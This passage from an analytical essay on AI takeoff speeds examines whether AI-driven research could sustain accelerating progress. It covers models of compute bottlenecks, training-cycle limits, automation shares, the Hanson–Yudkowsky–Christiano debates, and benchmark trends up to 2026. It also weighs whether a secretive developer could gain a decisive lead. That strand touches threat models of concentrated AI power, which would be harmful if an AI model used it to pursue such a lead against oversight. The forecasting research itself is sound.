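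The improvements may also be narrow. AI systems could get much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Efficiency and research ability would then accelerate, while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy lagged behind. So the lead in step 5 might be a lead of years in training models cheaply, yet give the developer little ability to out-compete or overpower anyone.

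Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, and call the weaker condition above "self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean compressing years of progress into months, which requires self-sustaining acceleration but not infinite growth.

### Loops through chips and investment

The reasoning so far applies to a fixed number and quality of chips. AI could also improve the chips, either by designing better ones for existing factories or by finding better ways to make them. Ord describes a simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AIs do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the remaining doublings fit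 into the fourth year.

Solomonoff's model leaves out the fact that the research gets harder, but the historical returns for chips have been very good. Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run, and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since factories also get cheaper with practice and scale. They also measure effort by spending, much of which goes to equipment rather than researchers, so they aren't directly comparable with the software figures.

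The chip loop is slow. A developer can use better software almost immediately, but better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A new chip design that an existing factory could make would arrive sooner than a new manufacturing process, but still not within a lead of a few weeks. Many AI companies also buy chips from the same suppliers, so a developer that helped a supplier might also help its rivals.

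Investment provides another loop. Better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model adds this loop to the condition, which in simplified notation becomes

$$S + m\,(P + Q) > 1$$

$S$ is the strength of the software loop, the product in the previous condition. $m$ is the percentage by which income rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, where income is either one company's revenue or the output of the whole economy. $P$ is the percentage by which capability rises with 1% more training compute and data. $Q$ is the percentage by which it rises with 1% more compute for running experiments and AI researchers, once the resulting discoveries have improved the algorithms. If the software loop came to 0.8 and the two kinds of spending together added 0.25, the total would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate, whereas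 with software alone it would have slowed down.

This loop is already running within individual AI companies, which use their growing income to buy chips. Secrecy would weaken it, because a hidden system brings in no sales and attracts few investors. Even a developer with plenty of other income would have to wait for new chips and data centres. During a lead of a few months, a secretive developer would have to rely almost entirely on better software for the chips it already had.

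## Compute, training time and other limits on the loop

Better software for the same chips still takes experiments, training runs and data, and a developer doesn't get more of these just because it has more AI researchers. A shortage of any of these could slow or stop the feedback loop, even if the returns to research effort, r, are above 1.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a developer's chips limit how many ideas it can test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the research staff grew a thousandfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments as before.

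Researchers with more time to think about each experiment can make up for some of this by choosing better ideas, catching errors before a run starts and designing smaller tests. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for every car on the road.

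A standard formula combines experimental compute $K$ and research labour $L$ into total research effort $F$. With equal weights, it is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The table shows how many times research effort grows when a developer adds researchers but no compute:

| σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
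|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | 330 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are. With σ at 0.5, the cap is twice the original effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as in the simple model without compute. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is the stricter one from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in which labour's weight reduces λ. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI.

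They tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they measured how strongly the companies shifted from staff towards compute. They did this in two ways and got opposite results.

The first version measures total research compute. The companies used far more of it per employee as it got cheaper, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other. The second version measures how many experiments a company can run near the size of the largest current models. If a company doubles its research compute while its largest training run becomes four times as big, it can run only half as many. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive faster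 than researchers did, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research compute is about nine times the compute for final runs. In the first version, a wrong fraction would not affect the result as long as the true fraction stayed constant. In the second version, the assumption also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that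 this estimate could be badly wrong.

The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. Most of their checks gave values between 1.5 and 2.8, but a different calculation of that price gave 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, even though they consider an explosion implausible when the value is below 1.

The dispute is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. A developer could get around the shortage by learning from small experiments. If results from runs using a thousandth of the compute carried over reliably, it could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu hold the ability to learn from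 small experiments constant, but AI researchers might improve it. Chan and colleagues note that people already extrapolate successfully from very small runs. They also warn that researchers may learn little from such runs about what works as models get larger.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some better methods need a lot of compute before they help much. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

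In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and co-authors measured how much gains in AI efficiency depend on scale. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then projected the differences to frontier scale. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, for everything else.

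This would be bad news for a developer trying to improve quickly on fixed chips. It would keep the gains it already had, but its next discoveries might pay off only in training runs it couldn't afford. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula for capability:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 100, improving $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving $A$ further, from 100 to a million, adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

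They reply to this pessimistic reading that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company that will soon have ten times as many chips has little reason to work out how best to use the ones it has. If a company gave AI researchers a fixed supply of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

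Both explanations fit the history. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's evidence disproves the usual assumption that an algorithmic gain is equally large at every scale. But the evidence can't show what researchers would have found if they had been looking for something else.

### Training runs that last months

A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI researchers needed a run that long, a developer with a six-month lead could train at most two generations in that time, however quickly its researchers had ideas.

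Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from this delay. His model has a reproduction number, $R$, much like the one for an infection. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by how much harder further progress has become. When $R$ is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If a cycle takes time $\tau$, the effects of that gain can't grow faster than

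$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

which means multiplying by $R$ once per cycle. With $R$ at 1.5 and three-month cycles, they can grow about fivefold in a year. More researchers can bring the developer closer to the limit, but only a shorter cycle or a larger $R$ can raise it.

Tom Davidson and three co-authors argued in 2023 that developers can improve a model significantly without expensive retraining. Chan and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that a developer might upgrade the same model repeatedly after its main training. Some other improvements don't need a new training run either, such as faster code for running a model, which immediately lets the developer run more copies.

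Better algorithms can also shorten training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make training four times as efficient between each run and the next. The developer could use each gain to double the effective compute of the next run and halve its length. Runs of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 weeks would produce five generations in about 23 weeks, while a developer that kept to 12-week runs would have finished only one. Ord says growth to infinity would require cycles that shrink in this way. However, the researchers would have to find the last fourfold gain in days.

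Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far either workaround can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back the loop. Retraining looks more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one, but a three-month delay could use up all of a short lead.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI does 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest, the human part soon limits the whole. Tadepalli calculates how severe the limit is. Suppose AI can do a share $p$ of the tasks, has unlimited compute for them, and leaves the entire human staff free for the others. Compared with what that staff could do without AI, research effort can grow by at most a factor of

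$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

σ measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for less work on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model by Epoch AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

A few tasks that are hard to automate therefore needn't stop an explosion, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek studied a broader version of the problem in a 2026 working paper, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* According to Chan and colleagues, the paper gives conditions under which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks aren't automated.

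The working paper treats fields of research as a network in which discoveries in one field help the others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the test is the dominant eigenvalue of a table of elasticities, a single number for the strength of the whole network. Progress accelerates if it exceeds 1. As an invented example, take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the top row of the matrix, a 1% advance in software speeds up software progress by 0.8%, and a 1% advance in hardware speeds it up by 0.4%. The bottom row gives the same two effects for hardware progress. Each field would slow down by itself, since its effect on its own progress (0.8 for software, 0.5 for hardware) is below 1. Together they accelerate, because the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is about 1.08. This doesn't help a secretive developer much in the short run, because better hardware takes years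 to arrive.

Burtsev applies the same mathematics to companies. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's, the pair reaches 1.1, which is above the threshold although neither company is above it alone. If one company stopped sharing its advances, it would break the loop between them and the pair's figure would fall back to 0.8, even if that company kept learning from the other.

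How much of AI research will be hard to automate is largely unknown. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars, and their returns diminished much faster than those from human work. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it shows that they can get stuck but not how often.

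The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues that put the whole loop below its threshold also depends on how much AI adds to research. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to add about 15% to research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic's models gained roughly 16 points from early 2025, while its staff reported becoming about four times as productive. That comes to 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

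### Efficiency as the weaker return

If a developer automated more tasks without making its AI more efficient, the same amount of AI labour would have to cover more kinds of work. Tadepalli therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (the research output from each unit of inference compute on those tasks). In his model, both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, and whichever has the weaker return determines whether progress accelerates.

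The two returns are

$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

where $g_E$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_H$ is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Both returns have to exceed 1.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated $g_H$ from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. He calculated from the range of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributed 46% of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to more compute.

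Tadepalli's central estimate of the return was 3.45 for capability, well above 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency. He then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. He says the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

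The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combined four estimates of the growth rate. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, continuously compounded. The fourth, 0.09, is the part of Gundlach's total that doesn't depend on scale. Dividing it by Tadepalli's figure for research growth, 0.86, gives an efficiency return of about 0.1, at which the loop would fade quickly. The disputed role of scale could therefore decide the outcome even if AI learned to do nearly every research task.

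Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of experiments would add to the limits it includes. The model may also be too pessimistic, because it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient at a task people already do. Much of research lacks the clear success criteria of METR's tasks, so the human share may shrink more slowly than the time horizon in the capability estimate implies.

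### Data and feedback from the world

Language models have learned largely from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced human examples with automatic checking. The model makes many attempts, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. Much of AI research also suits this method, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, researchers may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover before they get a result. More AI researchers could plan better studies, but they couldn't speed up these biological processes.

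People disagree about how much of past progress came from data. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish better filtering of internet text, which seems to be a one-time gain, from building new practice tasks for models. AI systems might help with the second, but nobody knows how many useful tasks they could make.

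Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition for a narrow acceleration, in easily checked research skills, to carry over to the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy:

$$G + P > 1$$

$G$ is the strength of the loop through narrow research skills. $P$ is the percentage by which the effect of efficiency on broad abilities changes when efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose $G$ is 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, but each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of efficiency on broad abilities by 0.3%. Then $P$ is -0.3 and $G + P$ is 0.9, so broad abilities don't accelerate.

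A narrow acceleration might still become broad. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system working only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. Without such a discovery, secrecy would make the data problem worse. A hidden system can practise on programs and proofs inside the company, but it gets no feedback from customers who use it for other work.

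### Ceilings and growth spurts

To show how a growth spurt would end, Cunningham and colleagues use two algorithms that are both necessary for training a model. The costs of the two add up, so overall efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

AI improves only the second algorithm, so as $A_2$ rises, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the first.

With invented numbers, suppose the second algorithm accounts for 90 of every 100 dollars of training cost. Write $s$ for its share of the total, which starts at 0.9. In the formula from Cunningham and colleagues, overall progress accelerates while

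$$a + bs - (1-s) > 1$$

Here $a$ is the effect of past progress on the second algorithm's further improvement, and $b$ is how strongly overall efficiency affects that improvement by making AI more capable. If $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 1, the left-hand side starts at 1.2 and progress speeds up. Once AI has cut the cost of the second algorithm from 90 dollars to 40, $s$ is 0.8 and the left-hand side is exactly 1. Progress slows from then on. By then training is only twice as efficient as at the start, and it can never become more than ten times as efficient unless somebody improves the first algorithm.

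Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, for example in making a model run faster. Designing a new architecture is harder to automate because testing each idea takes a lot of resources. A new architecture could also start another spurt of progress. Burtsev similarly argues that as a research paradigm approaches its limit, progress becomes so hard that $R$ falls below 1, but that a major scientific advance could move the limit further away.

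Step 5 of the secrecy argument depends more on the length of the spurt than on whether it continues indefinitely. A tenfold gain in efficiency that rivals couldn't copy would still be a valuable lead, though much smaller than the lead from an explosion that continued for many orders of magnitude.

### Experiments on labour and compute

More historical data probably won't settle the argument over experimental compute, because companies added staff and chips at the same time. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials instead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Such a trial would be expensive at a frontier company, so they also propose replacing the human researchers with AI agents.

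The easiest test they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If managers say that more researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, σ is probably close to zero. But it would be hard to tell a moderate shortage from no serious shortage using their answers. In the table at the start of this section, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish the two.

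A hundredfold increase would distinguish the two cases much better, since research effort would roughly double in the first and grow 35-fold in the second. AI agents make a test of that size affordable, at least on a small model. The experimenters would have to vary the compute as well as the number of agents. If a hundred agents stalled but made progress once they had more chips, compute was the limit. If they stayed stuck, their own ability would be the more likely cause.

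## Whether progress has been gradual or sudden

Nobody has run experiments of that kind at a frontier company, so people have mostly used history to argue about the speed of takeoff. At first they relied on other technologies and human evolution, because AI had little history of its own. They can now compare those older arguments with several years of measurements of AI.

### Hanson and the small innovations

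The main critique of a sudden takeoff comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson argued that progress in almost any field comes from many small innovations made by many different groups. These groups trade with one another and copy one another's ideas, so a group that is ahead in one thing still depends on outsiders for nearly everything else. For a single AI project to overtake the rest of the world, its discoveries would have to be worth more than everyone else's combined.

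He thought this would apply to AI too, because an intelligent system mostly needs to know a lot. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing everyday facts into a computer since 1984.

Hanson expected growth to speed up. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he pointed out that the world economy's growth rate had jumped abruptly with farming and again with industry, and that another jump of similar size could make the economy double in weeks or months. But he expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, so he is more a critic of step 5, in which one developer pulls away, than of fast progress in general.

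Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions, such as valves and ploughs, had not changed their inventors' brains. An AI that improved its own design would also become a better researcher, so he considered the history of those inventions a poor guide to AI progress.

Language models have given each side some support. They needed an enormous amount of text, as one might expect if building a capable AI is mostly a matter of giving it knowledge. However, nobody had to enter the facts by hand, and the models learned law, chemistry and programming from the same text with a single learning method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

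### Christiano's slightly worse AI

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI should come first, because many people are trying to build such an AI and a slightly worse version of anything is usually easier to build. If the powerful system could transform the world, the slightly worse one could transform it nearly as much. The powerful system would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed, and its owner's rivals would also have good AI.

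Christiano similarly argued that before anyone has AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have AI that is mediocre at it, and research will already have sped up somewhat.

Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs 19% growth a year and a one-year doubling needs 100%, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern economic history. AI Impacts, a research project, looked for times when the economy had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found some, but none since about 3000 BC.

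*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a difficulty with this test. AI could improve gradually for years while it was a small part of the economy, then very quickly become most of it. A comment under it, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple case in which AI output adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first year in which total output doubles is the one that begins with AI output equal to human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to that level, so the total had already doubled once, and the takeoff just counts as slow.

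The result changes quickly with the growth rate. The table applies the same method to other rates and holds human output constant:

| AI output grows each year by a factor of | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling, compared with human output | Growth of total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 100% | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 times |
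| 10 | 12.5% | 1.1 times |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. That rate is almost exactly on the dividing line. But revenue captures only part of what AI produces, and a growth rate from the industry's early years may not last until AI matches human output.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and in the comment the estimate rises from an earlier 30% to between 40% and 50%. Expecting superhuman AI sooner is enough to raise this estimate. If such AI is three years away, the economy can't complete a four-year doubling first, so takeoff will count as fast however smoothly the technology improves.

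Gradual progress can still be fast. In Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden drops at the scale of a millimetre but is still steep enough to be a bad place to ski.

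### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in 2021 with an argument from human evolution. He thought chimpanzees had at least 95% of the machinery in a human brain, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. A system can therefore have nearly all the necessary parts but little impact, and a small design change may then give it abilities in many fields at once.

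Christiano had already argued that evolution is weak evidence about how suddenly AI will progress, because natural selection was not optimising for usefulness. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses his argument that selection acts on individuals, who hardly benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, so it did not favour the traits that let humanity as a whole dominate the world. A trait that isn't under selection can change very suddenly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

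Yudkowsky thought this explained why AI might take a different path from evolution, but that it gave no reason to expect a smooth path. He accepted that people looking back could always find a precursor. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, it was an almost identical pile of uranium and graphite that produced hardly any power. AlphaFold was a clear forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

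He also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic output, because laws and institutions limit what people can do with it. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when testing and approval take most of the time. He expected the economy to stay roughly on its usual path until a system was powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports the claim that general ability can have a threshold, but it is weaker evidence about speed. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before they built anything like a rocket. Much of the difference in impact between humans and chimpanzees came from knowledge that many groups built up and shared over generations, which is closer to Hanson's account.

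### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Byrnes makes a more specific case for a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the brain does, eventually will. As evidence that a suitable learning algorithm exists, he points to the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people invented farming, computers and spacecraft without any change to that design.

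His numbers are very different from those for language models:

| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Training time, from nothing to adult human level | Perhaps a couple of weeks |
| Research needed to go from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

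Byrnes says that in AI 2027, crossing the same gap in ability takes millions of person-years of research. He thinks language models get most of their power from imitating human writing, which brings quick gains but makes it unclear how to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it well past that level.

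An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but says people could have invented Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases much earlier. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians despite a million-dollar prize. An Anthropic mathematician has reportedly presented a proof with Claude's help. If the proof is correct, it still wouldn't show that it had been easy to find, but it would count against Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine.

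Another objection, based on Christiano's argument, is that developers could use more speed, more copies and larger models to make up for the weaknesses of an early brain-like system, so that it became useful well before it reached human level. Byrnes replies that progress can be smooth only if some obstacle takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one that would allow impressive results while holding off superintelligence. Critics who expect a takeoff of six months to a few years suggest compute as that obstacle. It has driven progress in AI so far, and they expect it to matter for later methods too. In a postscript from July 2026, Byrnes says the long run of efficiency gains in language models came from their reliance on data and compute, so it wouldn't carry over to brain-like AI.

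This depends heavily on the estimate of one graphics card, which Byrnes bases largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. If the true figure were 10,000 times higher, a developer would need a data centre and would face many of the limits that today's companies face.

Byrnes's scenario also changes the argument about secrecy. A tiny project would be easy to hide because it would need little money and no unusual buildings, and its system might reach superintelligence before anyone had used it for ordinary work. But Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and groups could train such a system once the method was known, so the leader's whole advantage would depend on keeping the algorithm secret. He thinks that even with excellent secrecy and a long lead, the leader could deliberately slow the takeoff by months at best.

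### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is probably the best single measure of general progress. The top score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. The pace therefore nearly doubled once, around April 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

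Cunningham and colleagues interpret index points in terms of training compute. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, enough to add 9 to 10.5 points a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, and a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same gain in compute, they add another 7. Together these would raise the index by 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than it has actually risen.

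The companies were rapidly adding chips, staff and money throughout, which could explain the steady rise without a self-sustaining acceleration. The index doesn't show what would have happened to a developer with a fixed supply of chips.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a more dramatic picture.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
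| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time nearer four months, which would still mean about eightfold growth in a year.

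METR's time-horizon measurements can no longer distinguish a sudden jump in 2026 from steady progress, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates a model's horizon from how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data can't show where it would begin to fail. METR would need longer tasks to tell whether the next model's horizon was 20 hours or 200.

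Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, scores reported by the ARC Prize Foundation rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. On the same day as the September result, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% using software with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so part of that result depends on the tools around the model.

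Such jumps don't require a jump in underlying ability. A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and it often follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $k$ is how similar in difficulty the benchmark's problems are. If $k$ is 0.39, a rise of 17 index points takes a score from 5% to about 98%. The best models gained roughly that much between the summer of 2025 and September 2026. At that $k$, one index point adds about two percentage points to a score of 5% but almost ten to a score of 50%.

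ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. The best models probably gained about eight index points between March and September 2026, so $k$ would have to be about 0.73, nearly twice as high. The puzzles may be very similar in difficulty. Developers may also have worked on this kind of puzzle once the benchmark was public, in which case the score rose faster than general ability.

### How close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration

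Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI does not yet add enough to research for acceleration to sustain itself. They used the three-part condition given earlier, in which the product of the terms must be greater than 1.

They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They took the effect of efficiency on capability, 6.5, from the relationship between compute and the index. The effect of capability on research effort therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

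To compare this with what AI had actually contributed, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey for the release of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so the gain per point is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point. To reach 15% a point over the same range, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

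The inputs are weak, and Cunningham and colleagues admit to having almost no evidence on how much capability adds to research effort. The first row of the following table is their calculation, and each of the other rows changes one input:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
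| Research effort grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 32% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| Staff became 12 times as productive | 15% | 17% |

Published estimates support some of these alternatives. A 2026 estimate that includes improvements at every stage of development found that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which alone would put AI above the threshold. But this estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year, leaving none of the index's rise to be explained by growth in training compute.

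Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains didn't speed up to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is higher than 15%.

The productivity figures are no more reliable. Technical workers in METR's survey gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. The 12-times figure comes from informal polls at Anthropic that METR gave little weight to. Those polls also concerned a more capable internal model, which was presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spreading the productivity gain over those extra points would bring the gain per point back to about 15% or lower.

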